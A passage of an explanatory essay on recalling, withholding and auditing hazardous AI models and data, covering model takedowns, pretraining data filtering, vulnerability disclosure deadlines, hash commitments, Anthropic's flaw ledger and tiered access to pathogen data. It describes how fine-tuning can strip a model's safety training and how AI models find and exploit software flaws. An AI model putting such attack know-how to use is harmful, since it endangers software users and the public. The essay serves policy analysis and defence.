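Runway, the company that created the image generator Stable Diffusion 1.5, removed it from the model-sharing site Hugging Face on 29 August 2024. Critics had wanted this because, according to IEEE Spectrum's *Was an AI Image Generator Taken Down for Making Child Porn?* (2024), the model was particularly implicated in producing child abuse images. Eight months earlier, Thiel had recommended that people stop distributing versions without safety measures. Runway did not mention any of this. ABC News' *Child abuse images removed from AI image-generator training source, researchers say* reported that the company called the removal a "planned deprecation" of models and code that nobody was actively maintaining.

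The removal ended official distribution but did not affect existing copies or the models derived from them. Researchers mainly lost a reference copy from the developer. Without it, or at least its hash, they can't be sure that an unofficial copy is unaltered.

In 2022, Hugging Face restricted GPT-4chan, a model that the YouTuber Yannic Kilcher had trained on posts from a toxic section of the forum 4chan. Kilcher had also let bots post the model's output there. Hugging Face first disabled the feature that let visitors try the model in their browsers. It left the model up because it reasoned that the model's page and Kilcher's video clearly warned of the problems, according to an account in the AI Incident Database. After further criticism, it gated the download and then blocked it altogether. By then, The Gradient reported, people had downloaded the model more than 1,400 times, and several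 had made it available elsewhere.

The page stayed up with a notice describing what would count as misuse, so researchers could still read about the model, but they had no approved way to obtain it. In the discussion on that page, *ykilcher/gpt-4chan*, one participant had asked for an option between open access and none, citing medical datasets available only to approved applicants, in one case after a course on research ethics. Kilcher replied by asking for one concrete harm that GPT-4chan made possible but older models, or a simple list of swear words, did not. That is a fair question for anyone who wants a model withdrawn, and an auditor would need the weights to answer it.

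Whole collections can move in the same way. In July 2025, 404 Media reported that users had re-uploaded about 5,000 models for making sexual images of real people after one platform banned them.

### GitHub and the Exchange exploit

In early March 2021 Microsoft issued emergency patches for four flaws in Exchange, its email server software. Attackers were already using the flaws to break into organisations. About a week later a security researcher, Nguyen Jang, posted a proof of concept (code that demonstrates how an attack works) on GitHub, which Microsoft owns. GitHub soon removed it. According to Malwarebytes' *ProxyLogon PoC becomes a game of whack a mole* (2021), GitHub cited its acceptable use policies and said that attackers were exploiting the flaw.

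Security researchers protested the removal for several reasons. Publishing such code is common practice, and Vice's *Researcher publishes code to exploit Microsoft Exchange vulnerabilities on GitHub* notes that Google's own research team often does it to educate others. Microsoft had already released a patch. Some researchers also accused GitHub of a double standard, because it had left up code that attacked patched flaws in other companies' products. Tenable, a security company, argued in *GitHub’s Role in, and Responsibility to, the Security Community* that the removal kept defenders from analysing the code and working out how to detect attacks, while the attackers carried on. Vumetric's *Microsoft's GitHub under fire after disappearing proof-of-concept exploit* (2021) pointed out that the code also remained on other sites.

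Malwarebytes had some sympathy with Microsoft, because a patch protects only the servers whose owners have installed it. Packet Storm's *Critics Fume After Github Removes Exploit Code For Exchange Vulnerabilities* reported that 125,000 servers were still unpatched a day before Jang posted his code. It also reported that at least ten organised hacking groups were already exploiting the flaws. Those groups didn't need Jang's code, so removing it could only hinder less skilled attackers, who might otherwise have joined in while so many servers were exposed.

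GitHub asked the security community for comments in April and then changed its rules. G5 Cyber Security's *GitHub’s new policies allow removal of PoC exploits used in attacks* explains that the new policy lets GitHub take down a proof of concept when attackers are using it. Researchers wanted more freedom than this, but the published rule replaced a decision that looked like an owner protecting its own product. Because the rule depends on current attacks rather than on what the code could do in principle, the reason for a removal weakens as people install the patch.

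### What an incomplete recall achieves

Supporters of recalls can accept most of this evidence, because they need only show that a recall makes misuse harder. In some of these cases it probably did. Peng and colleagues searched for the original DukeMTMC and could not find it, so a casual user would probably have failed too. People who wanted GPT-4chan after Hugging Face blocked it had to find someone else's upload and trust that nobody had tampered with it. A determined abuser will do that, but many people who would misuse a model out of curiosity or spite may not bother.

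Nobody in these cases measured how much misuse the recall prevented, so the size of the benefit is a guess. The loss of scrutiny is also hard to measure, but an owner can reduce it by giving researchers an official way to access the artifact. Researchers had no such option for MS-Celeb-1M or GPT-4chan.

The stronger reply to the open-science case is that if recalls fail as often as the critics say, owners should be more reluctant to release dangerous weights in the first place. *Deep Ignorance* (O'Brien, Casper and colleagues, 2025) quotes the *International AI Safety Report* on open weights: once people can download them, there is "no way to implement a wholesale rollback of all existing copies". An owner who waits can still publish later, but can't reverse that decision once it is made. This reply doesn't address the critics' other complaint, that outsiders can't examine the model while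 the owner waits.

### Filtering before training

A developer can avoid part of this dilemma by removing hazardous material before training, as some developers of biological models have done with data on viruses. The model never learns the material, so publishing its weights carries less risk. O'Brien and colleagues, from the research group EleutherAI, the UK AI Security Institute and Oxford, tested the idea on biological knowledge that could help someone make weapons.

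The researchers first had a language model draw up a list of keywords from 24,453 scientific documents. Their strong filter discarded every training document that contained at least two of the keywords, which removed 8.42 per cent of the main training data. A weaker version passed suspect documents from the last stage of training to a second program, which restored the harmless biology documents. Filtering used less than 1 per cent as much computing power as training. The researchers then trained several models of 6.9 billion parameters from scratch, some on filtered data and others on the full data.

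The team tested the models on a public set of multiple-choice questions about facts that are related to biological threats but are not themselves dangerous. Always choosing the longest of the four options scored 46 per cent, compared with 25 per cent expected from random guessing. The team therefore removed questions that other models could answer from the options alone, and built a harder version in which a model judges each answer separately. On the harder version, the filtered models did no better than chance. Their scores on unrelated subjects did not fall.

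The filtered models also resisted retraining. Developers usually make a model safe after training by teaching it to refuse or by suppressing what it knows, and attackers can undo this with a few hundred or fewer steps of further training. The filtered models withstood 10,000 steps on about 300 million tokens (word fragments) of biology text related to threats. O'Brien and colleagues concede that this is not very much in absolute terms, because an attacker who can run a hundred steps could probably run thousands. They think good training material would be harder for an attacker to get than computing power.

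Filtering has clear limits. When the researchers gave a filtered model a passage containing the answer, it could use the passage, so a model with a search tool could look up what it had never learned. Adding a method that disrupts the model's internal handling of dangerous topics helped with this, but no combination withstood retraining and supplied passages together. Filtering also seems to work for precise knowledge but not for tendencies such as producing abusive text, which can emerge without any particular document. The models tested were also small and weak by current standards.

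Moonshot, a Chinese AI company, has tried something similar on a far larger model, for hacking rather than biology. *Moonshot releases Kimi K3.1 Pro and says it cut its hacking skills* (Constantin, 2026) reports that the company removed cyberattack material from training while preparing to publish the weights. The model's score on a hacking test fell from 90.5 to 81 per cent, which doubled the share of the test it failed. But its predecessor, Kimi K3, had scored only 33 per cent, so the new model kept about five-sixths of the improvement.

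It makes sense that the effect was smaller than in *Deep Ignorance*. Maier (2026) explains in *Kimi K3.1 Pro* that the new model has the same base as Kimi K3 and differs mainly in its post-training, the later stage in which a developer refines a model's skills. If Moonshot filtered only that stage, the base model kept whatever it had already learned about hacking. General programming skill also carries over to hacking, and no filter can remove it without ruining the model for ordinary work.

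### Can outsiders verify the filtering?

Outsiders can measure what a finished model can do. In July 2026, two government institutes, Britain's UK AISI and America's CAISI, published *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities*. According to The Decoder's *Kimi K3 trails frontier US models by a wide margin*, they found that the model was well behind the leading American models on offensive tasks and that its safeguards did not block requests to develop exploits. When Moonshot announced Kimi K3.1 Pro in October, it offered the model only through its own apps and API and promised the weights by 4 November, as Maier noted. With the weights, anyone with the equipment could run similar tests. But they still couldn't check that the score fell by 9.5 points without the version that scored 90.5 per cent, which appears to exist only inside Moonshot.

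A low score alone doesn't show that a developer filtered the data. The developer might have suppressed the knowledge afterwards, in which case it could come back. *Deep Ignorance* suggests a way to tell the difference. When O'Brien and colleagues retrained their models on ordinary encyclopedia text, the dangerous knowledge soon returned in models where it had only been suppressed, but not in the filtered ones. An auditor with white-box access could run the same experiment without handling hazardous training material. The result would be evidence, not proof, since a better suppression method might also withstand retraining.

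The direct evidence is in the training data and the developer's records, and developers publish little of either. O'Brien and colleagues found that several leading companies mentioned filtering harmful content, but none gave precise details of what they had removed, how, how much, or how they had judged the result. The EU's AI Act requires developers of general-purpose models to publish a summary of their training content. *Quality Assessment of Public Summary of Training Content for GPAI models* (2026) offers a checklist for judging these summaries, with questions such as whether the information in a field is relevant, but an assessor can complete much of it without seeing the data. The EU's code of practice also asks developers to describe their filtering, but according to *Copyright in AI Pre-Training Data Filtering* (2025), it does not require verifiable controls or independent audits.

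Outsiders can sometimes search a substitute for unreleased training data. *Empirical Privacy Variance* (2025) depended on OpenAI's GPT-2 not having learned from the Enron emails, a well-known collection of company correspondence. OpenAI never released GPT-2's training data, so the paper searched a public reconstruction of it for exact matches, every entry that mentioned Enron, and particular secrets from the emails. Reading the Enron entries and running the other searches turned up nothing from the collection. This is reasonable evidence, but the reconstruction may differ from the original in the documents that matter, and most recent models have no such reconstruction.

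A better solution would be for developers to produce evidence as they train. *Training Witnesses* (Liu and Sharma, 2026) proposes a signed log with one entry for each update to the model, containing a hash of the data used and compact fingerprints of the model before and after. A checker confirms that each entry follows from the last, and random replays of a few updates test whether the recorded data produced the recorded change. A developer who added undeclared training would either change the model enough to show up in the fingerprints or risk discovery in a replay. In the largest test, on a model of about 2 billion parameters, logging increased training time by at most 19 per cent and memory use by at most 11 per cent.

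This method would answer some questions about filtering, but not the main one, which is whether the filter removed a whole subject. The log must start when training does, so it can't help with existing models, and Kimi K3 is more than a thousand times larger than anything Liu and Sharma tested. The full set of checks also requires the developer to disclose its training data. If only the weights are public, the method can still certify that a particular set of test questions stayed out of training. But that check looks for specific text, so it can miss documents that no auditor has thought to look for and rewritten versions with different hashes.

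An auditor checking whether a filter removed the right material needs to see both what it kept and what it removed. O'Brien and colleagues published their filtering code and models, which is far more than most developers do, but withheld the removed documents as a precaution.

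## The case for secrecy with a deadline: software vulnerabilities and exploits

People who look for flaws in software usually keep each one secret for only a limited time, so outsiders can eventually check it. Their practice, coordinated vulnerability disclosure, has five steps:

1. A researcher finds a vulnerability, meaning a flaw that an attacker could exploit, and reproduces it.
2. The researcher reports it privately to the software's vendor or, for open-source software, to the project's maintainers, and tells them when the details will become public.
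3. The vendor or maintainers confirm the flaw and release a patch.
4. Users install the patch. Some researchers hold back the details a little longer to give them time.
5. The researcher publishes the details. If the deadline passes without a patch, the researcher normally publishes anyway.

Secrecy protects users while they have no defence, and the deadline gives the vendor a reason to hurry. Publication then lets outsiders check whether the flaw was real, whether the patch works and how long the vendor took. It also restrains the researcher, who knows other experts will read the report.

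### How deadlines replaced vendor silence

Researchers once disagreed about whether to wait for a patch before publishing a flaw. Supporters of full disclosure published all the details immediately, because users can't protect themselves from flaws they don't know about and vendors often ignored private reports. Vendors wanted researchers to stay silent until a patch was ready, however long that took.

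Project Zero, a Google team that looks for flaws in widely used software, adopted disclosure deadlines after its members had spent over a decade letting vendors decide when flaws were made public. Project Zero (2019), in an FAQ last updated in July 2025, reports that many fixes took more than six months and that vendors never fixed some flaws. Waiting is safe only if nobody else knows about the flaw, and the team saw growing evidence that attackers were finding the same flaws.

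Google's Project Zero gave every vendor 90 days to fix a vulnerability before the team published the details. In 2015, Google and Microsoft argued over how strictly Google applied this rule, according to Tech Brew. That year, Project Zero added a 14-day grace period for vendors about to release a fix, after one vendor's monthly update fell two days past a deadline.

By July 2025, Project Zero had reported 2,131 flaws under the rule, and vendors had fixed 95.5 per cent of them by the deadline or within the grace period. Of the 1,927 flaws covered since the grace period was introduced, vendors fixed 1,629 within 90 days, or about 85 per cent, and another 238 in the extra fortnight. Project Zero published the remaining 60 without a patch.

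These figures can't show how fast the same vendors would have acted without a deadline, but Project Zero reports that one vendor became 40 per cent faster over seven years and another doubled the frequency of its security updates. It also accepts that some vendors put its reports ahead of others that had no deadline, so part of the improvement may have come from delaying fixes for flaws that other people reported. Even so, other teams copied the approach, including Facebook's researchers in 2020, according to the ITPro article *Google's Project Zero trials 120 day disclosure window for new software flaws*.

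In July 2025 Project Zero began announcing its reports while the flaws were still secret. Within about a week of reporting a flaw to a vendor, it now publishes the names of the vendor and product, the date of the report, and the deadline. Willis (2025) explains that the main aim was to help companies that build on other companies' products. For example, a chip maker's patch doesn't protect a phone's owner until the phone's manufacturer includes it in an update, and the manufacturer may not know that a patch is coming.

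The early notice also helps auditors, because outsiders can see that a secret report exists, count the days and tell if it never appears. Willis argued that attackers gain nothing useful, because the notice contains no technical details. The security expert Bruce Schneier wrote in *Google Project Zero Changes Its Disclosure Policy* (Schneier on Security, 2025) that he had mixed feelings about the change. Attackers can now use AI to search a named product for flaws cheaply, so the notice probably helps them more than it did in 2025.

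### Why deadlines are getting shorter

In November 2026 Project Zero decided that 90 days was too long to wait before publishing a flaw. Silvanovich (2026), in *Policy and Disclosure*, explains that language models have made it more likely that several people, including attackers, will find the same flaw. The team now finds several flaws a week in software where it used to find a few a year. From February 2027 it will publish 60 days after reporting a flaw, and from January 2028 it will publish after 30 days.

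The publication date will no longer depend on when the vendor releases a patch. Under the rule in force since 2021, a flaw fixed on day 10 became public on day 40, and one fixed on day 89 became public on day 119. Under the new rule, both would become public on day 90. Project Zero used a similar rule in 2020, as Security Magazine reported at the time. The new rule is easy to audit because anyone who knows when a flaw was reported can work out when the details are due, without asking whether the vendor has fixed it.

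Three days later Anthropic, an AI company whose models also search for flaws, shortened its own deadlines. *Updating our coordinated vulnerability disclosure policy timelines* (2026) replaces the 90-day deadline with 30 days for serious flaws and 45 for the rest, starting with reports sent in January 2027. Anthropic is seeing more cases of different people finding the same flaw.

The two organisations disagree about how soon to publish after a patch comes out. Anthropic will generally wait 30 days before publishing full technical details, to give users time to install the patch. Silvanovich considers this delay pointless, because attackers with AI can work out the flaw from the patch almost immediately. If she is right, Anthropic's extra month delays auditors and protects few users. But her rule also keeps a flaw fixed on day 10 secret for another 80 days, unless the vendor asks for earlier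 publication.

Anthropic's deadlines are also harder for outsiders to check. Its *Coordinated vulnerability disclosure for Claude-discovered vulnerabilities* allows a 14-day extension when a maintainer is making progress, and lets the company move a deadline when a fix is exceptionally complex. These exceptions are sensible, but an outsider who sees a deadline pass can't tell whether Anthropic extended it or missed it.

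Short deadlines are risky because more of them will probably expire before a patch is ready. Project Zero used to respond that turning one of its reports into a working attack took considerable skill, but that answer is weaker now that models can do much of the work. Vendors raised the danger when Silvanovich's team consulted them, which is why the deadline is being shortened in stages.

### A hash commitment, step by step

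Until the details of a flaw are published, outsiders have only the finder's word that it exists. This became a serious problem on 7 April 2026, when Anthropic announced that Claude Mythos Preview, a model it was sharing only with selected partners, had found thousands of serious flaws in widely used software. In *Assessing Claude Mythos Preview's cybersecurity capabilities*, Carlini, Cheng and colleagues (2026) described only a few of them, because more than 99 per cent had no patch. They accepted that withholding the rest made some of their claims "difficult to verify".

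They therefore published 15 hashes of reports and exploit programs, and promised to release each document within 135 days of telling those responsible for the software. In an invented example of such a commitment, a tester of a kitchen app called TeaTimer writes this report on 3 March: "TeaTimer 2.1 rings ten seconds late after a pause."

1. She generates a random value of 128 bits, which she can write as 32 characters.
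2. She joins it to the report and computes the hash of the whole.
3. She posts the hash to a public mailing list and keeps the report and the random value to herself.
4. On 1 June, after the app's maker has released a patch, she publishes both.
5. Anyone can join them in the same way, compute the hash and compare it with the one in her March message.

If she has changed "ten" to "twelve", the hashes won't match. She can't fix this by looking for a different report with the same hash, because no known method could find one in any practical amount of time.

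She needs the random value because her report could otherwise be guessed. Suppose TeaTimer's testers all use a standard form with 40 features, 12 kinds of fault and 90 possible dates. That allows 43,200 different reports, and a laptop can hash them all in less than a second. Someone who did this in March would find the matching hash and learn about the fault months before the patch. With the random value included, the guesser would have to try about 3.4 × 10³⁸ versions of each report.

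The commitment proves that the text existed by 3 March and has not changed since, but not that the timer rings late. Carlini and colleagues likewise note that the files behind their own hashes "could be empty". The commitment also does not prove that the tester found the fault herself or listed every fault she knew about.

She could also cheat by choosing which reports to reveal. If she posted hashes of five contradictory reports and later revealed only the correct one, she would appear to have been right from the start. To catch this, someone must keep a list of every hash she posted and ask about any whose report she never revealed.

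### Anthropic's disclosure ledger

Since May 2026, Anthropic has published a dashboard and a ledger of the flaws that its models find in open-source software (Anthropic, 2026). It adds detail to each ledger entry as the flaw nears publication.

| Stage | What the public can see |
|---|---|
| Before Anthropic tells the maintainers | The hash and a commitment date |
| After it sends the report | Also the status, the discovery date and any severity ratings |
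| After the disclosure window closes | Also the project, the type of flaw, an identifier and the text behind the hash |
| If withdrawn or marked as a duplicate before publication | The hash and the commitment date, with a label |

Anthropic's *About this dashboard* (2026) explains how to check an entry. The hashed text is a file in a standard format that includes a description of the flaw, the steps to reproduce it, its severity ratings at the time and a hash of the program that demonstrates it. Once Anthropic reveals the flaw, anyone can download the file and check it as in the TeaTimer example.

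The published list of fields includes no separate random value. A long technical description is hard to guess word for word, so most entries are probably safe. But Anthropic leaves some fields blank when it doesn't yet have the information, which makes those entries easier to guess. Each identifier ends in eight apparently random characters, but these allow only about a trillion combinations, far fewer than a 128-bit value would.

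The ledger's dates are weaker evidence than the tester's mailing-list message because they come from Anthropic's own records and can be earlier than the day Anthropic computed or posted the hash. To prove a date, an outsider needs a copy that someone other than Anthropic saved. Coopersmith (2026), in *Anthropic's coordinated vulnerability disclosure dashboard*, made a partial record of this kind by emailing the headline figures to a public security list the day after the launch. Anthropic also publishes a hash of each dated version of the data, so people can check that their saved copies are genuine.

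Anthropic never removes a hash from the ledger, which makes it harder to hide failures by revealing only the successes. But the public never sees the text of duplicates or of findings that Anthropic withdraws before revealing them. In November, VulnCheck's *After 7-months, Glasswing Overwelms Maintainers with Underwhelming Findings* (2026) counted about 1,654 duplicates and 419 withdrawn findings, together 28 per cent of the ledger's 7,349 entries. Outsiders can't check most of Anthropic's reasons for setting them aside.

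### Who checks the findings

Six outside security firms review findings before Anthropic sends them to maintainers. A firm reproduces each problem, decides whether it is a real flaw, rates its severity and writes a report for the maintainers. By 2 November 2026 the models had produced 37,966 candidate findings. The firms had reviewed 6,376 of these and judged 6,009 (94.2 per cent) valid.

That rate is weak evidence about the other 31,590 candidates, because Anthropic prioritizes the ones that look most serious. The rate also includes duplicates and real flaws that the maintainers are unlikely to fix. The firms add a useful check, but they are not fully independent auditors, because Anthropic hires them and publishes the totals. Anthropic considers the number of patches a more reliable measure than the number of findings the firms confirm.

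Most of the findings that Anthropic had reported had not had this check. Of the 5,087 findings, 1,862 had gone through the firms and 3,225 had gone directly to maintainers, some of whom had asked for unreviewed findings. *Anthropic Fast-Tracks AI Bug Reports to OSS Maintainers* (Kovacs, 2026) describes a separate service, OSS Scanner, that sends AI-written reports without human review to projects that opt in. According to VulnCheck, the maintainers of curl, a widely used tool for transferring data, decided that 19 of 34 published reports from the service did not describe vulnerabilities. That is a small sample from one project, but it suggests that the firms' 94.2 per cent doesn't apply to unreviewed reports.

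Anthropic also compares its Claude models' severity ratings with the firms' ratings. The two matched exactly on 88 per cent of 1,868 findings, but agreement was much lower on the 302 findings that Claude rated critical. The firms rated only 170 of these (56 per cent) critical, 110 high and 22 medium or low.

In April, Carlini and colleagues cited 89 per cent agreement on 198 findings and estimated that, if that rate held, they would have over a thousand additional critical flaws. Overall agreement has barely changed, but the newer figures suggest that nearly half of the flaws Claude rates critical are less serious.

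### The April claims, seven months later

The company's critics objected that the April announcement asked the public to take too much on trust. flyingpenguin's *The Boy That Cried Mythos* complained that the long technical document published with the model had no list of catalogued flaws, no breakdown by severity and no timetable for disclosure. The ledger has since provided much of this:

| | 22 May 2026 | 2 November 2026 |
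|---|---|---|
| Candidates found | 23,019 | 37,966 |
| Reported to maintainers | 1,596 | 5,087 |
| Of these, sent without the firms' review | 1,129 | 3,225 |
| Patched | 75 | 629 |

There is now good evidence that many of the flaws were real. Maintainers had fixed 629, and they have no obvious reason to patch problems that don't exist. The outside firms had rated 1,411 findings on the ledger high or critical. These totals include flaws that Anthropic's models found after April, so they don't directly confirm the earlier claim of thousands, but they make it more believable.

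Outsiders can read only a small part of the evidence. Organisations that catalogue flaws had assigned CVE numbers, the standard public references, to 230 of Anthropic's findings. The dashboard listed fewer than 100 of those records, because the others were still within their disclosure windows or not yet public. The proportion of all candidates that had been patched had risen from under 1 per cent in April to 1.7 per cent.

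The dashboard listed 629 patched flaws, but VulnCheck found only 217 ledger entries marked as fixed. There was a similar gap in June, when Garrity's *Observations on Anthropic’s Vulnerability Disclosure Ledger* reported 27 such entries and flyingpenguin (2026) cited 75 fixes. Anthropic may mark an entry as fixed only when it reveals the flaw, which would explain both gaps, but it hasn't confirmed this.

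VulnCheck found only two entries marked as duplicates in September, but about 1,654 in November. Anthropic said it had discovered that many of its reports described flaws it had already reported, and its published totals fell as a result. Anthropic deserves credit for the correction, but the earlier totals were too high, and outsiders could not have known.

The ledger has been most useful for checking whether Anthropic meets its own deadlines. Garrity noticed in June that ten findings had passed 90 days without publication and that 168 more would do so within a month. In November Anthropic acknowledged that some serious findings were overdue, gave the maintainers another 30 days and promised to publish the reports afterwards. Outsiders could see from the ledger that Anthropic was late, but they couldn't make it publish on time. Garrity also complained that the ledger left out the one catalogued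 flaw that Anthropic had named in April, and the dashboard now includes it.

A larger gap in the deadlines is that the clock starts only when Anthropic reports a flaw. A finding waiting for review has no deadline, and the firms had confirmed 4,147 more findings than Anthropic had reported through them. Some of these were duplicates or already known, but Anthropic says many confirmed flaws are waiting because it lacks the capacity to report them. If VulnCheck's categories don't overlap, only about 190 ledger entries can be unreported findings, so most of the flaws in this queue seem to have no public hash. Anthropic could close this gap by publishing a hash of each candidate combined with a random value on the day its models find it.

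The ledger excludes flaws in commercial software, although the April announcement covered every major operating system and web browser. Quartz (2026) reported in May that Anthropic had started letting its partners share their findings with regulators, industry bodies and the public. Until then, the information had stayed inside the programme.

Outsiders could test the model's abilities without waiting for any of these disclosures. *Measuring LLMs' ability to develop exploits* (Cheng, Lucas and colleagues, 2026) reports the model's results on ExploitBench, which researchers at Carnegie Mellon University and the security company Bugcrowd built from 41 flaws that already had patches. The model achieved the highest level of success on 21 of them. Anthropic ran the test itself, but it gave the records to the test's creators, who verified the results. Flaws like these are comparatively safe to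 use in tests once users have installed the patches.

Such results support the claim that the model is good at writing exploits, but not the claim that it found thousands of new flaws. flyingpenguin also points out that outside teams reproduced Anthropic's showcase findings with cheaper models, including open-weight ones. These reproductions are further evidence that the flaws were real. They also cast some doubt on how exceptional the model was, though a flaw is easier to find for someone who already knows it exists.

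### Hazards that nobody can patch

A deadline works for software because it pressures someone who can remove the hazard, but a fixed period doesn't suit every flaw. Project Zero waited 216 days before publishing Spectre and Meltdown, two flaws in computer processors, and Anthropic expects to negotiate longer periods for critical infrastructure and for flaws in technical standards that many products share.

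Some hazardous data can be made safe in a similar way. If a dataset contains passwords, the account holders can change them, which makes the old ones useless. If it contains passport numbers, governments can issue new passports. The dataset's owner could reasonably withhold the affected files until a set date and then release them for inspection. But no date would make it safe to release a medical letter, because its contents remain private, or a picture of abuse.

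Data that could help someone make a pathogen more dangerous has no equivalent of a patch. Scientists may eventually develop a vaccine or a treatment, but that can take years, and the result protects only against particular diseases and doesn't reach everyone. A deadline wouldn't hurry them the way it hurries a software vendor. If the deadline arrived first, the owner would have to publish data that was still dangerous or break the promise to publish.

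Deadlines don't suit released model weights either, because nobody can recall the weights once they are out. Delay can help with unreleased weights when the danger is hacking. Anthropic gave its partners early access to Claude Mythos Preview so that they could fix flaws before other companies' models caught up, which Cheng and colleagues expected to happen within 6 to 12 months. Each patch makes the model less dangerous by removing something it could attack. But the model can also find new flaws in other software, so no release date is certain to be safe. A developer in this position would do better to base the release on the state of the world's defences than on a fixed date.

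An owner who can't promise publication can still use hash commitments. A laboratory that withholds pathogen data could publish a hash of the file combined with a random value, then show the file and the random value to an approved researcher years later. The researcher could confirm that the laboratory had not altered the file since publishing the hash, but everyone else would have to trust the researcher's account of its contents.

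## The case for vetted access: restricted pathogen data

Supporters of vetted access want managed access to some pathogen data, which means releasing the data only to people whose identity and purpose have been checked. They don't want these data posted openly, but they don't want them destroyed or hidden from everyone either. "Legitimate researchers should have access," Jassi Pannu of the Johns Hopkins Center for Health Security said in Axios' *AI's big biosecurity blind spot*, but she objects to posting such data where nobody can track who downloads them.

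Proponents of vetted access argue that most biological data carry little risk and should stay open. A small part, mainly measurements that link a virus's genes to how it spreads or causes disease, could help someone train a model to design a more dangerous virus. Vaccine researchers need the same measurements, so deleting them would also do harm.

Jaime Yassif, writing for the Nuclear Threat Initiative (NTI), a security non-profit, thinks that pulling back data that are already public is probably futile and possibly harmful to public health. But most of the data that future biological models will need do not exist yet, so their owners can still decide how to release them. Some companies already vet users of their biology products. NTI's *Risky Business* mentions programmes for OpenAI's GPT-Rosalind and Anthropic's Claude Science.

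A vetted auditor can examine the material itself, which is much better than relying on a hash or the owner's summary. Two older disputes show what can happen when no one has set up this kind of access.

### The influenza papers of 2011–12

In 2011 two teams separately made versions of H5N1 bird flu that could spread through the air between ferrets, which scientists use as stand-ins for people. Ron Fouchier's team in Rotterdam sent its paper to *Science*, and Yoshihiro Kawaoka's team at the University of Wisconsin–Madison sent theirs to *Nature*. In December the National Science Advisory Board for Biosecurity, which advises the US government, asked the journals to publish the conclusions without the details that would let someone repeat the experiments. It wanted the government to find a way to give those details to scientists and health officials who needed them.

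No system existed for giving vetted researchers access to the details redacted from the two papers, and nobody built one in time. It would have needed rules on who would hold the details, who would qualify to see them and which country's law would apply. A World Health Organization meeting on the papers in Geneva in February 2012 concluded that redaction was not workable for them and favoured publishing them in full after a delay.

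American law made vetted access harder. Export controls exempt openly published research, but details shared only with selected people could lose that exemption. Freedom of information law might also have required a government agency to release any details it held.

At the end of March the board read revised versions of both papers and reversed its advice. It voted unanimously to support full publication of Kawaoka's paper and 12 to 6 to support Fouchier's. Both had appeared by the end of June.

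The lack of an access system was only one reason the board reversed itself. The board also judged that the revised papers would not immediately help anyone cause harm, and that the findings could help health officials watch for dangerous changes in the wild virus. But without a way to share the details with selected readers, the journals could only publish them to everyone or withhold them from nearly everyone.

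### The botulinum toxin of 2013

In October 2013, Jason Barash and Stephen Arnon of the California Department of Public Health announced a new type of botulinum toxin in the *Journal of Infectious Diseases*. It came from bacteria found in a baby with botulism, and they called it type H. It would have been the first new type in about 40 years, and the standard antitoxins did not seem to neutralise it. After consulting several US agencies, Barash and Arnon withheld the toxin's genetic sequence until there was an effective antitoxin.

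Other laboratories then had little they could check. About 14 months later, scientists at the US Food and Drug Administration published a draft genome of the bacterium and described the toxin as a mosaic of two known types, A and F. In June 2015, 20 months after the announcement, Susan Maslanka and colleagues at the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention reported that existing type A antitoxin neutralised the toxin.

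The authors had therefore been waiting for an antitoxin that already existed, but it took other laboratories' work to show this. Their caution was reasonable at first because botulinum toxin is so lethal. But if a few approved toxin laboratories had received the sequence in 2013, they would probably have noticed the resemblance to type A and suggested retesting the type A antitoxin. They would also have needed the bacterium or the toxin to run the test, so vetted access to data isn't always enough for a check.

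### The evidence that data matter

The newer proposals concern training data for biological models, which resemble language models but learn from genetic or protein sequences instead of text. Restricting the data makes sense only if models trained without it are less capable.

*Securing Dual-Use Pathogen Data of Concern* (Bloomfield, Berke and colleagues, 2026) collects evidence that biological models do worse on tests about viruses when developers leave viral data out of training. ESM3, a model that generates proteins, did noticeably worse on such tests when its developers left out viral proteins. The developers of Evo 2, a model of genomes, left out viruses that infect eukaryotes, the group of organisms that includes animals, plants and fungi, and the model then did poorly on tests about viruses that infect people.

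Some of the same researchers later trained Evo 2 further on human viruses. It became better at predicting held-out viral sequences and at a task about how the COVID-19 virus escapes immunity. *Prioritizing High-Consequence Biological Capabilities in Evaluations of Artificial Intelligence Models* (Pannu, Bloomfield and colleagues, 2024) reports that the developers of an earlier genome model had also excluded viruses that infect eukaryotes from its training data. Within weeks, other scientists had retrained the model on such viruses.

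These results suggest that excluding data works until someone trains the model on that data. O'Brien and colleagues, who studied filtered language models, expected attackers to struggle to find good training material, but large collections of viral genomes are already public. The rules Bloomfield and colleagues propose cover only newly created data, so they would probably not have prevented either retraining.

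The evidence is also indirect. The tests measured how well models predict things about viruses, not whether anyone could use the models to make a dangerous one. They mostly concerned genetic sequences, while the strictest proposed controls apply to laboratory measurements of what viruses do. Bloomfield and colleagues say they are assuming that such measurements pose the greater danger. Some models already predict how well a virus will function from sequences alone, and the researchers accept that their scheme will need revising if that approach works well enough.

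### Five Biosecurity Data Levels

The scheme sorts new data into five Biosecurity Data Levels, or BDLs, according to what a model could learn from them. Each level keeps the safeguards of the level below and adds more. The name resembles that of the biosafety levels used in laboratories, but the systems are otherwise unrelated.

| Level | What a model could learn from the data | Access rule | Main safeguards added |
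|---|---|---|---|
| BDL-0 | Anything not listed below | Open | None required |
| BDL-1 | General patterns in viruses that infect eukaryotes | Managed access | Access logs, download limits, alerts for unusual behaviour, a record of the user's purpose |
| BDL-2 | How viruses that could cause pandemics in animals cross between species, persist or escape detection | Accredited identity | Hardware keys, watermarks |
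| BDL-3 | How viruses that infect people spread, cause disease or resist immunity and treatment | Approval of each use | A secure computing environment, decoy data, live risk scoring |
| BDL-4 | How variants of possible pandemic viruses become worse than the natural forms | Screening in advance | Facial recognition, fuller records of where data came from |

The secure environments at the top two levels are called trusted research environments. Approved users send their code to the data instead of downloading it, and staff check the results before anything leaves. Health researchers already work this way with patient records, for example through OpenSAFELY in England. Bloomfield and colleagues acknowledge that nobody has shown this working for large AI training runs, which need far more computing power. They want Congress to pay for a shared platform so that small laboratories can comply.

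Several of these safeguards would also help auditors. Access logs would show who had obtained a dataset, which nobody could establish for most of the withdrawn datasets discussed in earlier sections. Auditors could use the watermarks to test whether a model was trained on the data. Inside a secure environment, they could also get direct evidence of what a restricted dataset contributes by training one model with it and another without it, then comparing the two. However, the scheme would bar users from taking out the weights of a model trained on the most hazardous data, so anyone who doubted the results would have to apply for access and repeat the work inside.

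Other safeguards could hinder auditors. An auditor looking for hazardous entries might download in unusual patterns, combine datasets in odd ways and open the decoys, and the system would flag all of these as signs of misuse. Some of the tools are also unproven. Checking a user's identity from typing habits takes months of observation, and Bloomfield and colleagues concede that hiding data from the people analysing them may be impossible.

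### Who would classify the data

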